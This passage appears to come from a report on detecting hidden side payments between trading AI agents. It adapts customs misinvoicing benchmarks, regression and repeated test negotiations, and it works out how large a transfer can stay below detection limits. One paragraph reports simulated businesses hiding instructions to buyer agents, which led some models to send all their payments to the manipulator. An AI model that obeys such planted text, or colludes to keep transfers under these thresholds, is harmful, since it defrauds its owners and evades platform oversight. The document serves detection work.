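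In a follow-up, *Testing UNCTAD and UNODC statistical methods to measure illicit financial flows* (2021), Barcarolo, Frantz and colleagues accept that the benchmark leads to an underestimate and recommend observable market prices where they exist. UNCTAD's *Towards a Statistical Framework* (2024) goes further and calls for a market-based filter in such cases. It also describes the 99% of transactions as being between "affiliated entities". The original study sorts the intermediaries by location, not owner, so common ownership is a plausible inference that the customs records did not establish.

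### How far the benchmark moves

Suppose a job is worth $100, and 40% of the trades in a market include a side payment that raises the price to $130. If the other 60% are priced at $100, the average price is $112. Measured against that average, the trades with side payments look overpriced by $18 instead of $30, and the other trades look underpriced by $12. These gaps cancel out, since 40% of $18 equals 60% of $12. The gaps always cancel when the benchmark is the average of the same trades, so an investigator who adds them up across the whole market will find a net transfer of zero, however large the side payments are.

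The median does better. With 40% of trades overpriced, the median price is still $100, and it rises to $130 only when most trades are overpriced. But this assumes that all honest prices are the same. In the last column of the table, both honest and overpriced trades have normally distributed price noise of $10.

| Share of trades overpriced by $30 | Average price ($) | Median without price noise ($) | Median with price noise of $10 ($) |
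|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103 | 100 | 101.40 |
| 20% | 106 | 100 | 103.20 |
| 40% | 112 | 100 | 109.20 |
| 60% | 118 | 130 | 120.80 |

When prices are noisy, using the median protects the benchmark well if a tenth or a fifth of the trades are overpriced. When 40% are overpriced, the median shifts more than three-quarters as far as the average does. The overpriced trades fill the top of the distribution, so the middle trade is one of the more expensive honest ones.

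It takes fewer corrupt trades to distort quartile bounds than to distort the median. Once more than a quarter of trades are at $130, the upper quartile is also $130, and in the example without noise the filter flags nothing. A few corrupt pairs in a large market of AI agents would hardly affect the median. But if only a handful of agents on a platform do a certain kind of job, two or three of them may make most of the trades, and their prices should not then serve as the benchmark for their own behaviour.

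### The European Union's "fair prices"

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tries to remove suspicious trades before it estimates a benchmark. Arsenis, Perrotta and Torti (2015), in *The Estimation of Fair Prices of Traded Goods from Outlier-Free Trade Data*, explain the method. For each combination of product, country of origin and importing country, they take the total quantity *Q* and value *V* for every month, usually over four years. They then fit a straight line through the origin, so that value is proportional to quantity. The slope of the line is the estimated price:

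fair price = Σ(*V* × *Q*) / Σ(*Q*²).

A computer checks how far each month lies from a line fitted to all the other months. If any month is too far away, the computer deletes the one with the most influence on the result, refits the line and checks again. When no outliers remain, it tests every original month against the final line, in case it deleted a good one. For frozen boneless beef imported into the Netherlands from Brazil between 2011 and 2015, this gave a fair price of about €6 a kilogram. Keeping the three outliers at about €3.60 would have pulled the line well below that.

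The formula weights large quantities heavily. The previous section's example had nine single translations priced from $90 to $130, including the one with the side payment, and an honest order of ten documents for $820. A line through all ten trades has a slope of $83.82, because the bulk order dominates both sums. At a 10% significance level, the search deletes the bulk order and then the $130 invoice, and the fair price is $100.75, close to the true $100. At a 5% level, the search keeps the $130 invoice, and the fair price is $104. The search barely works here, and it treats an ordinary bulk discount as an anomaly.

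An analyst who uses this method assumes that the price stayed roughly constant over the period and that most trades were honest. Arsenis and colleagues advise particular caution if the line's goodness of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.7. A good fit shows only that the prices were consistent. If every exporter declares 20% less than the true price, the points still lie along a line, but the "fair price" is 20% too low.

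### The trading partner's record

The partner's record is a different kind of benchmark because it covers the same trade, not a similar one. *How helpful are mirror statistics for Customs reform?* (Grigoriou, Kalizinje and Raballand) describes how customs administrations compare the importing and exporting countries' records to find false values, goods declared under the wrong code, and smuggling. It reports that the largest gaps usually involve fewer than ten products in a country, often ones officers already consider risky, such as sugar, rice, clothes and phones.

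The comparison cannot expose a side payment in a price that both parties record truthfully, because both sets of books show the same $130. It can do so only if the goods change hands more than once. *‘Terrible Transactions’* (Fowler), a campaign group's account of Brazilian iron ore, gives an average declared export price of $116.90 a ton in 2011, while Chinese importers reported paying $178.40. Both figures could be accurate if an intermediary bought at the first price and resold at the second. The comparison would then expose the intermediary's margin, even though nobody had made a false declaration. An investigator could look for the same pattern when one agent buys a job from a partner at a low price and resells it to an outsider.

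The iron ore figures also show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Brazil's exports were underpriced by $61.50 a ton measured against the Chinese records, but by $22.76 measured against the average international price of $139.66. Fowler blames profits moved through Switzerland, but freight may explain part of the larger gap, because China includes shipping and insurance in the value of its imports, while export prices normally exclude them.

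Honest differences of this kind make customs comparisons very noisy. Analysts often allow 10% for shipping and insurance, but one study that UNCTAD summarises put the average cost at 2.4% of export value for gold leaving or entering Africa and 10.7% for manganese. Goods also pass through third countries. When Canada and China spent two years reconciling their figures, indirect trade through places such as Hong Kong and the United States explained over 90% of the difference in their goods trade. Grigoriou and colleagues cite research on 17,790 pairs of countries in which barely half the trade had a plausible ratio of imports to exports.

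The last column of the Swiss table is a good example. The gap in the gold records is ten times the undervaluation that the price filter found. For copper, other countries reported exports to Switzerland worth more than 500 times what Switzerland recorded as imports. Mehrotra and Carbonnier think this is mostly because Swiss firms buy copper on paper and send it elsewhere, so it never enters Switzerland.

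Matching the records of two AI agents on the same platform should be much easier than matching two countries' trade statistics, because there are no ports, freight or year-end shipping delays to confuse the agents' records. A platform could also match them immediately, whereas Grigoriou and colleagues say that exporters' late reporting makes real-time comparison almost impossible for customs. This matching is worth doing first because it would remove false declarations from the investigation.

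### Cost plus a margin

Tax authorities sometimes estimate an arm's-length price by taking the seller's costs for a job and adding the markup that independent sellers earn on similar work. If the job cost $80 and comparable sellers add 25%, the benchmark is $100. The method needs no other sales of the same item, so it suits one-off jobs, but it depends on honest cost figures and an appropriate markup.

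An agent's costs may be easier to check than a human contractor's, because a platform can log the computing time and paid services that a job uses. But an accomplice could run up unnecessary costs to justify a high price. An efficient agent that spends $40 on a job might also honestly charge $100, as its slower competitors do, even though the cost-based benchmark would be $50.

Cost is a particularly poor guide to the price of information. A seller may have spent thousands of dollars collecting a dataset, but another copy costs almost nothing. The benchmark for a sale could be a few cents or the whole cost of collection, depending on how the analyst divides that cost among customers. A buyer that wants exclusive use might reasonably pay more than either.

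### Computing time, bespoke jobs and data

Standard computing time comes closest to having a commodity price among the things agents might trade. AI models run mainly on specialised chips called GPUs, which companies rent out by the hour. Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, report that major exchanges are working with new benchmark providers to make this time a tradable asset. The exchange company CME planned to list futures contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and B200, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reports that the launch slipped because regulators had not approved it in time. An investigator can use the underlying price indices without waiting for the futures, since a firm called Silicon Data already publishes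 them daily.

Even here, there is more than one possible benchmark. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If one agent buys 1,000 hours from another at $3.50, it pays $760 more than it would at the index price but $30 less than at the median advertised price. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods, so the gap between them is not simply a discount off the advertised price. 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese news report, that the market is also fragmented, with prices that differ by provider and rental length, and that an unused hour is lost for good. A provider with idle chips may therefore have an honest reason to sell very cheaply. A fair comparison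 would have to match the chip, date, rental length and provider type, much as the gold study had to match purity.

Bespoke subtasks and datasets have no such quotes. If one agent asks another to check a contract, clean up a customer list or find a fault in a program, the amount of work and the quality required may differ each time. One approach is to price the standard parts separately. If a $130 job used $50 of computing time and $10 of database access, outside prices would account for $60. The other $70 would pay for the seller's skill and profit, but it could also include the hidden $30.

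For that remainder, an investigator would need evidence from other agents. The following ways of getting it are proposals and have not been tested for finding side payments between AI agents.

### Other agents' prices

Posted prices are the easiest to collect, but they can be far from what buyers actually pay, as the computing example shows. A colluding seller could also advertise translations at $130 when its only customer is its accomplice. A platform should therefore give a posted price little weight unless it can see unrelated buyers regularly paying it.

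Prices from trades between unrelated agents are stronger evidence, because someone has actually paid them. But it is hard to know which agents are unrelated. UNCTAD notes that no comprehensive database of multinational companies and their affiliates exists, even though companies have to register. Agents can be even harder to connect, because two agents with different owners may belong to the same colluding group, and one owner can run several agents under different names. The platform might start by excluding trades between agents that deal with each other unusually often, although this would also remove trades between some honest long-term partners. As with soya, there may then be too few trades left for a benchmark.

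Competing quotes can price a job that nobody has done before. Before an agent orders a $130 job from its usual partner, the platform could send the same description to five other agents and ask for binding offers. The benchmark should be the median offer, not the lowest. If honest offers average $100 with price noise of $10, the lowest of five will average about $88, so an ordinary $100 job would look $12 too expensive.

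Quotes are only useful if the bidders are independent. In human bid-rigging, firms that have agreed to lose often submit high offers to make the winner's price look reasonable. Two accomplices quoting $135 and $140 could do the same for the $130 job. The platform could make this harder by choosing the bidders itself and hiding the buyer's identity. It would also have to give the bidders some real work, because agents that never win a contract have little reason to prepare careful offers.

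### Re-running a negotiation

Because the agents are software, an investigator could copy the buyer as it was just before a negotiation and run the negotiation again with a different seller. Customs officers can't do this. It would give a price for the same job, on the same day, from the same buyer.

The closest existing experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people and items, and 161 items sold in at least two of them. The experiment shows that re-running a market of agents is practical, but that one re-run is not enough to set a benchmark. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 in one version and $38 in another, where a weaker model represented the seller. Anthropic wanted to compare models, not to look for side payments, and did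 not bring in neutral counterparties.

To test the $130 job, an investigator would restore the buyer's agent with its original instructions, budget and memory, and replace the seller with one that has no connection to either party. The new seller would need the same information about the job, similar costs and, given the bike example, the same underlying model. The investigator would repeat the negotiation perhaps 25 times. If prices varied with a standard deviation of $10, their average would have a standard error of $2, small enough to detect a $30 gap clearly.

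If the buyer believes that the neutral seller is its partner, it may offer $130 again, and the neutral seller would accept. The investigator should therefore run one set of negotiations under the partner's name and another under an unfamiliar name. If the buyer pays about $130 in the first set and $102 in the second, it is treating its partner differently. If it pays about $128 to everyone, it is probably just a poor negotiator. The other benchmarks can't separate these two explanations, because they compare the buyer's price with what other buyers paid.

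The method requires a complete copy of at least one agent, which a platform may not have if the agent runs on its owner's computers. The copy must behave as the original did, even if it can tell that the negotiation is not real. The neutral seller must also be able to match the quality of the real partner's work. If the partner's work is better, the buyer may have a good reason to pay it $130 and the neutral seller $102, and the re-runs would show the same gap as a side payment.

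## How much honest prices vary

A job with a benchmark price of $100 might sell for $85 one day and $120 the next without any side payment. Comparing similar trades removes some of this variation, but much of the rest comes from things nobody records, such as differences in bargaining skill. A difference in skill can push the price the same way in every trade between two agents, just as a regular side payment would.

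### Why honest prices differ

| Cause | Example for a $100 translation | What the record would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A contract needs more care than a menu | Type, length and quality of the work |
| Quantity | Ten documents cost $82 each | Quantity |
| Time | Computing costs more this month | Date |
| Delivery terms | The price includes a round of corrections | Terms of the order |
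| Urgency | The buyer needs the work this afternoon | Deadline, and how much a delay would cost the buyer |
| Bargaining skill | The seller's agent negotiates better | Model and instructions of both agents |
| Recording error | The log shows one document instead of ten | A second record of the same trade |

An investigator can adjust prices for differences in the work, quantity, date and terms if the platform records them. Quality differences are the hardest to describe, and customs data often omit them. Records of Swiss gold imports, for example, didn't include the gold's purity. An investigator can't adjust for a recording error, but can correct it by checking the entry against the other party's books.

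A deadline reveals only part of a buyer's urgency. Two buyers may both want a translation by five o'clock, one because it will otherwise lose a contract and the other out of impatience. Some language models seem to react to urgency less than one might expect. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a simulated house sale in which the buyer's target was $225,000 and its limit was $235,000. In one version, the instructions described a buyer with young children, no other leads and a wife who kept asking for a house. When the experimenters left out the description of the house, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini consistently settled at about $225,000, however weak or strong the buyer's position was.

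### Adjusting prices by regression

An investigator can remove the effect of recorded features with a regression, which estimates how much each feature usually adds to the price or takes off it. For translations, the equation might be

ln *p* = *a* + *β*₁ ln *q* + *β*₂ *d* + *r*,

where *p* is the unit price, *q* is the quantity, and *d* is 1 for same-day work and 0 otherwise. The constant *a* is the logarithm of the usual price for one document with a normal deadline. The residual *r* is the part of the log price that the features don't explain, and the investigator screens this instead of the price. Other features, such as the length of the document, would each add a term. Logarithms turn the effects into percentages, so same-day work adds the same proportion to a cheap job as to an expensive one.

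Suppose past trades give *a* = ln 100, *β*₁ = −0.086 and *β*₂ = 0.18. The predicted price for an order of ten documents is then $82 per document. The honest bulk order that accounted for most of the apparent misinvoicing in the earlier ten-trade example now has a residual of zero. A $130 invoice for one document with a normal deadline has a residual of ln(130/100), or 0.26. If that invoice was for same-day work, the predicted price is about $120, so the residual is only 0.08.

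The adjustment helps only if the traders can't manipulate the recorded features. Two accomplices could label an ordinary job as same-day work and so disguise almost $20 of a $30 side payment. A platform can check when the seller delivered the translation, but not whether the buyer needed it that day.

How much noise the regression removes depends on *R*², the share of the variance in log prices that the features explain:

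standard deviation of *r* = standard deviation of ln *p* × √(1 − *R*²).

Features that explain half of the variance reduce the noise by only 29%. To halve the noise, they have to explain three-quarters of it.

The choice of features also matters, because a regression can remove the side payment along with the noise. If it includes a separate term for each pair of agents, that term will absorb any constant overpayment between them, and the pair's residuals will average zero. A term for each seller will absorb part of the overpayment. Suppose a seller does half its jobs for an accomplice at $130 and half for other customers at $100. The seller's term will settle midway between the two prices on the logarithmic scale, so the accomplice will seem to overpay by 14% instead of 30%, and the honest customers will seem to underpay by 12%. But without a term for each seller, an agent whose work really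 is better than average will look overpriced in every trade. One solution is to estimate the seller's usual premium only from trades with customers that have no suspected link to it, if there are enough such trades.

### Measured spreads in trade and retail prices

Prices vary widely even within a single customs product code. UN Comtrade's *Standard Unit Values* (2007) examines 51,945 samples from the UN's trade statistics database. Each sample covers the imports or exports of one six-digit product code in one year from 2000 to 2004. In 65% of the samples, the interquartile range of unit values was larger than the median.

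If prices follow a lognormal distribution, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.71 in log price. A price one standard deviation above the median is then about twice the median, so a $130 invoice for a $100 job would be unremarkable. The following examples are from 2004 exports.

| Product | Lower quartile ($) | Median ($) | Upper quartile ($) | Interquartile range ÷ median |
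|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon, per kg | 10.47 | 12.93 | 16.28 | 0.45 |
| Car tyres, each | 28.12 | 41.20 | 54.68 | 0.64 |
| Butter, per kg | 1.82 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.65 |
| Boneless beef, per kg | 2.75 | 4.98 | 7.43 | 0.94 |
| Vitamin A and its derivatives, per kg | 16.35 | 26.91 | 58.69 | 1.57 |
| Pure-bred breeding horses and donkeys, each | 3,249 | 11,334 | 33,033 | 2.63 |

Even for butter, the upper quartile is 85% above the lower one. The UN statisticians' filter marked prices more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles on a logarithmic scale. For vitamin A, it marked 43 of the 279 prices as too high. Those 43 records made up less than 0.1% of the weight but 29% of the value, at an average of more than $11,000 a kilogram. They may be tiny shipments of specialised preparations, or mistakes. The horse data include a more obvious mistake, a record of 218,927 animals at $1.20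 each, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of all the animals in the sample.

The UN figures support taking logarithms before the regression. In 92% of the samples, the upper half of the interquartile range was wider than the lower half, and taking logarithms removed most of this lopsidedness. Extreme prices remained, however. The same filter rejected 4.7% of all prices, compared with the 0.7% or so it would reject if log prices were normally distributed. An investigator who assumes a normal distribution will therefore flag far more prices as impossible than there are side payments.

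These spreads overstate honest variation because the samples include any misinvoiced trades. Retail prices are a cleaner source, since a barcode identifies the exact product and a shop has no reason to hide a payment to a customer in its prices. Kaplan and Menzio, in *The Morphology of Price Dispersion*, studied more than 300 million purchases that about 50,000 American households recorded with scanners from 2004 to 2009. They divided each price by the average for the same good in the same local market and quarter. The standard deviation averaged 19% for goods with the same barcode and 36% when they grouped products that differed only in brand or size.

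On a $100 job, those percentages would mean price noise of $19 and $36. On a platform that groups all "translations" together, the noise is probably close to $36 or more.

Kaplan and Menzio also found that only about 10% of the variance came from some shops being more expensive overall. Another 25% to 45% came from similarly expensive shops charging different prices for a particular good, and the rest from one shop charging different prices on different occasions, such as during a sale. *Relative Price Dispersion* (Kaplan, Menzio and colleagues, 2019) attributes 30% of the variance within a single week to lasting differences in how retailers price one good relative to their others. For example, a shop may always be expensive for coffee but not for bread. An agent that always charges a high price for one type of job would look much the same whether it had an honest pricing policy or used that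 job to collect side payments.

Averaging many purchases doesn't remove these differences either. Kaplan and Menzio compared what each household paid for its whole basket in a quarter with what the same goods would have cost at average prices, and found a standard deviation of between 9% and 14%. A household at the 90th percentile paid about 22% more than one at the 10th. If each price varied independently with a standard deviation of 19%, a household that spent equal amounts on 100 goods would typically end up within about 2% of the average. The choice of shop explained half of the variation between households, but only a tenth of the variation between individual purchases. People keep going back to the same shops, so differences between shops don't average out the way sales and other temporary changes do.

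### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal, the source of the bike example in the previous section, also gives an idea of how much honest prices between agents vary. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Everyone had a budget of $100, and for a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system without consulting their owners. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

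In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents made 782 deals across all four markets, with a median price of $12 and an average of $20.05.

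Anthropic regressed price on the buyer's and seller's models, with a separate term for each item and each market. The item terms control for whatever stays the same when an item sells more than once, such as a bike's condition. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both effects were statistically significant, but Anthropic warns that they may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities to trade.

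Individual cases could differ much more, as the bike's prices of $65 and $38 did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and the buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The gaps of $27 for the bike and $30 for the ruby were unusually large, based on a rough estimate from the published test results. For 44 items, Opus was the seller in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Opus received $3.64 more on average (*p* = 0.011). In a paired test on 44 items, that *p*-value corresponds to an average difference of about 2.66 standard errors. The standard error was therefore about $1.37, and the standard deviation of the differences was $1.37 × √44, or about $9, roughly a third of either gap.

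The $9 includes the noise in both sales. If the two were independent and equally noisy, the standard deviation of a single price was $9 ÷ √2, or about $6.40. That is about a third of the average price in the experiment, well above the 19% that Kaplan and Menzio found for barcoded goods, even though each item in the experiment had the same owner and sold in the same week. But the 44 items may have had a different average price from the rest, and a few expensive ones could account for much of the spread.

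A blog post by dgallitelli, drawing on the experiment's technical appendix, gives the average price for each combination of models. The deals total 364, so they presumably come from the two mixed markets.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price ($) | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | 24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 19.69 | 52 |
| Haiku | Opus | 18.84 | 104 |
| Opus | Opus | 18.63 | 115 |

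When a strong seller faced a weak buyer, the average price was $5.55, or 30%, higher than when both agents were strong. But the two averages cover different items. In Anthropic's regression, which compares sales of the same item, replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer raised the price by only $2.45. Much of the 30% gap may therefore come from differences in the items sold rather than in bargaining skill.

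The owners did not notice the difference in skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Asking an owner whether a price seemed fair would therefore be a poor way to check a flagged trade.

### Why a skill gap can look like a side payment

To see why repeated trades don't solve this problem, split the honest variation *e* into a lasting part *m* and a part *v* that changes from trade to trade. The lasting part might come from one agent's better model. For *n* trades between the same two agents, the average gap from the benchmark is

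*s* + *m* + (average of *v*),

where *s* is again the hidden transfer per unit. The average of *v* shrinks towards zero as trades accumulate, but nothing happens to *m*. With enough trades, an investigator can estimate *s* + *m* very precisely and still not know whether any of it is a side payment.

In Project Deal, the two model effects add up to $5.13, or 26% of the average price. This is the expected change in an item's price when a strong seller and a weak buyer replace a weak seller and a strong buyer. If the same proportion applied to a $100 job, the skill gap would move the price by $26, almost as much as the $30 side payment.

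An investigator could treat each agent's model as another recorded feature and subtract the usual effect of that pairing of seller and buyer models. Estimating each pairing separately would be better than adding one effect for the seller to another for the buyer. In the blog's raw averages, Opus sellers got $4.49 more than Haiku sellers when the buyer was Haiku, but slightly less when the buyer was Opus. Differences between items may have caused some of this, but a strong seller may also have an advantage only over a weak buyer.

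When a weak buyer repeatedly overpays a strong seller, the difference in skill can explain the price. Repeated overpayment by a strong buyer to a weak seller deserves more attention at the same price, because skill does not explain it.

Comparing a seller's prices across customers can help distinguish skill from a side payment. A skilled seller should be able to charge all its weak customers more, whereas a side payment should appear only in trades with an accomplice. If a seller charges one customer $130 and charges ten others that use the same model and similar instructions about $100, skill is an unlikely explanation. The test needs several similar customers, and it fails if the seller receives side payments from most of them.

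### Other experiments with negotiating agents

Experiments differ on how large the skill effect is and on which side of the trade it matters. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over cars, electronic devices and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. Compared with this baseline, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

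In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models had similar effects, so a correction from one market may be badly wrong in another. The percentages in Zhu and colleagues' comparison are also calculated from average payments of more than $1 million, so they depend mainly on the most expensive products.

The buyer's budget also affected the price. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers a budget 20% above the retail price, and others less. Buyers with more to spend tended to accept an offer as soon as they could afford it, and the average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budgets. Some of the weaker models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to sell below cost in about 8% of cases, despite instructions not to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly reports that less capable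 models in simulated supply contracts were more likely to accept terms that left them worse off than no deal.

A platform could add the model and the budget to its regression, but a model's weakness may vary between jobs. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) divides negotiations into five groups by the most that the buyer was willing to pay. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 captured between 44% and 50% of the available gain in every group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 42% and 48%. The shares of weaker models varied more between groups. A single adjustment for a weak model would therefore be too large for some jobs and too small for others.

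Owners' instructions can affect prices more than the model does. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy or sell the same used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Participants' bonuses depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents captured, so they all had the same goal. They could also test their instructions before submitting them. Outcomes still varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves.

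Outcomes varied with who wrote the instructions, so randomness in the language model did not cause this variation. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and numerical representations of the text explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. Some owners will therefore repeatedly overpay because they write poor instructions, and this too would look like a regular side payment.

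With an *R*² of 63%, an investigator who could read the instructions would reduce the noise by about 39%. But adjusting for the whole text is risky, because if an owner told an agent to pay a particular partner more, the regression could treat that instruction as an ordinary cause of high prices and remove the side payment from the residual. It would be safer to adjust only for general features of the instructions, such as an opening offer or a price limit, and to read anything about particular partners separately.

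Project Deal found much less effect from instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an account of a large competition between negotiating agents, reports that dominant instructions did help agents claim more of the value when they reached a deal. The results may differ because the competitors and the people in the Toyota experiment were trying to write effective instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees described their preferences in a short interview and some mainly wanted to be nice to colleagues. The experiments also used different models and goods.

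Agents' prices may vary less when nobody gives the agents individual instructions. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compares people and language-model agents in a simulated auction, where each chose a reserve price, the lowest bid a seller will accept. The people's reserve prices averaged 27.3, with a standard deviation of 23.2. By default, the agents chose lower prices that varied less, both between agents and from one decision to the next. If most agents on a platform used the same model and standard instructions, honest prices might be unusually close together, making a side payment easier to see. The Toyota experiment suggests that this advantage would shrink once owners began to write their own instructions.

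### How far the experiments generalise

Some simulated markets can't be used to estimate price noise. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that Microsoft built to study how agents find businesses, talk to them and place orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The experimenters chose an average price and a standard deviation for each item, then drew the businesses' prices from that distribution, so the spread of listed prices is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding about agents.

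The simulation shows how buyers' habits could keep honest prices different. Buyers chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If agents don't compare offers, a fast seller can keep charging more than its competitors. A buyer that keeps accepting this seller's offers because they arrive first will repeatedly overpay the same partner without any agreement between them. The selection rates don't show how much extra buyers would pay for speed, so an investigator can't use them to decide how large a price gap to accept as honest.

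Deception can have the same effect. Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. The stronger models mostly resisted, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Such a buyer has been deceived, but its payments alone would look similar to those of a buyer colluding with the seller.

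Project Deal used real goods, but its participants all worked at one AI company and spent money that Anthropic had given them. They sold second-hand belongings at a median price of $12, and there is little reason to expect the same effects, in dollars or even in percentages, in a $10,000 order for data. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents did not learn from earlier purchases. In a lasting market, overcharged owners might switch to better models or other sellers, which would reduce the gaps between honest prices. Long-term trading partners might also develop discounts and loyalties that none of these experiments could produce.

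The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain differently. A platform should therefore use the experiments to decide what to record, but measure price noise in its own market. It could start with residuals from trades between apparently unrelated agents, grouped by kind of job and combination of models, and recalculate when many agents change model. Re-running one negotiation with a neutral seller, as described in the previous section, would show how much the price varies when the owners, instructions and models stay the same. That figure would be a lower limit on price noise, because agents in the market also differ in all three.

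## How large a transfer must be to be seen

A price screen can detect a side payment only if the payment is large compared with price noise. In the examples below, each job has a benchmark price of $100 and price noise is 20% of the benchmark, close to the 19% that Kaplan and Menzio measured for identical goods in shops. Honest prices follow a normal distribution unless stated otherwise.

### Checking one trade at a time

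Suppose a platform flags any price more than 40% above or below the benchmark. A job with an honest price of $100 can carry a side payment of up to $40 and still pass. Because the platform checks each trade separately, it never adds up the small payments. A hundred such jobs priced at $130 each would move $3,000 in side payments, and all of them would pass.

Real prices vary, so the platform would flag some of the corrupt trades. If the side payment is $30 and price noise is $20, about 31% of the corrupt prices would be above $140. But the platform would also flag about 4.6% of honest prices, half of them for being too low. Over 25 trades, a pair that adds $30 every time is almost certain to have at least one flagged price, but an honest pair has a 69% chance of one too. Counting flags would make the two easier to tell apart, but the platform would still treat $139 as normal and $141 as suspicious.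 Averaging the gaps avoids this because it uses the size of each one.

### Averaging a pair's trades

The investigator averages how far prices are above the benchmark, as a percentage, across *n* trades between the same two agents. Let *σ* be the price noise, also as a percentage of the benchmark. If the pair is honest and its trades are independent, this average varies around zero with a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*.

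The investigator first chooses a false-positive rate, which sets the limit for the average gap. A normal variable has a 0.1% chance of being more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean, so for a rate of 0.1% the limit is 3.09 × *σ*/√*n*. Next comes the power, the probability that the test flags a real transfer of a given size. If the pair adds a constant markup *δ*, its average gap varies around *δ* instead of zero. For 90% power, *δ* must be 1.28 standard deviations above the limit. The smallest detectable markup is therefore

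*δ* = (*z* for the false-positive rate + *z* for power) × *σ*/√*n*,

where the two *z* values here are 3.09 and 1.28. This is a standard calculation. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026) gives it the other way round, with power as a function of the sample size. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a version for proportions to work out how many items a factory should inspect before it stops a production line.

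| Trades | Limit for the average gap | Smallest detectable markup | Hidden total ($) | Value of the trades at the benchmark ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | 87.4% | 87 | 100 |
| 25 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 437 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 6.2% | 8.7% | 874 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1,749 | 40,000 |

If two agents make four times as many trades, the smallest detectable markup per trade halves, but the total they can transfer without detection doubles. A hidden transfer is detectable only if it stands out from the summed gaps in honest prices, and this sum grows with √*n*, where *n* is the number of trades, because high and low prices partly cancel out. The total a pair can hide therefore grows with the number of trades, but becomes a smaller share of what the two agents trade.

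The chance of detection rises gradually with the markup, so the "smallest detectable" markup is not a sharp boundary. Over 25 trades, the test detects an 8.7% markup about 18% of the time, a 12.4% markup half the time, and a 17.5% markup 90% of the time.

A single $130 invoice has less than a 6% chance of exceeding the limit for one trade. If the seller adds $30 to every job, nine trades give a 90% chance of detecting it. With price noise of 36%, Kaplan and Menzio's figure for more loosely grouped goods, the same chance takes 28 trades. At the original noise level, a platform willing to flag one honest pair in 20 would need only four.

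### How often agents trade with each other

In Project Deal, the 69 agents could form 2,346 pairs, but Anthropic recorded only 186 deals in the market whose goods changed hands. Most pairs never traded, and few can have traded often. Price noise in that market was estimated in the previous section at about a third of the average price, so a side payment in a single sale would have been detectable only if it raised the price to almost two and a half times the benchmark.

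Larger payment systems have more data. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for online services in a digital currency tied to the dollar. It counts 136.7 million payments on one blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, across 718,668 links between a payer and a recipient. The average of 190 payments per link is enough to detect a markup of 6.3%. But in one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, or more than 93,000 each, so a typical link must have far fewer than 190. The blockchain also doesn't record a benchmark price for what each payment bought.

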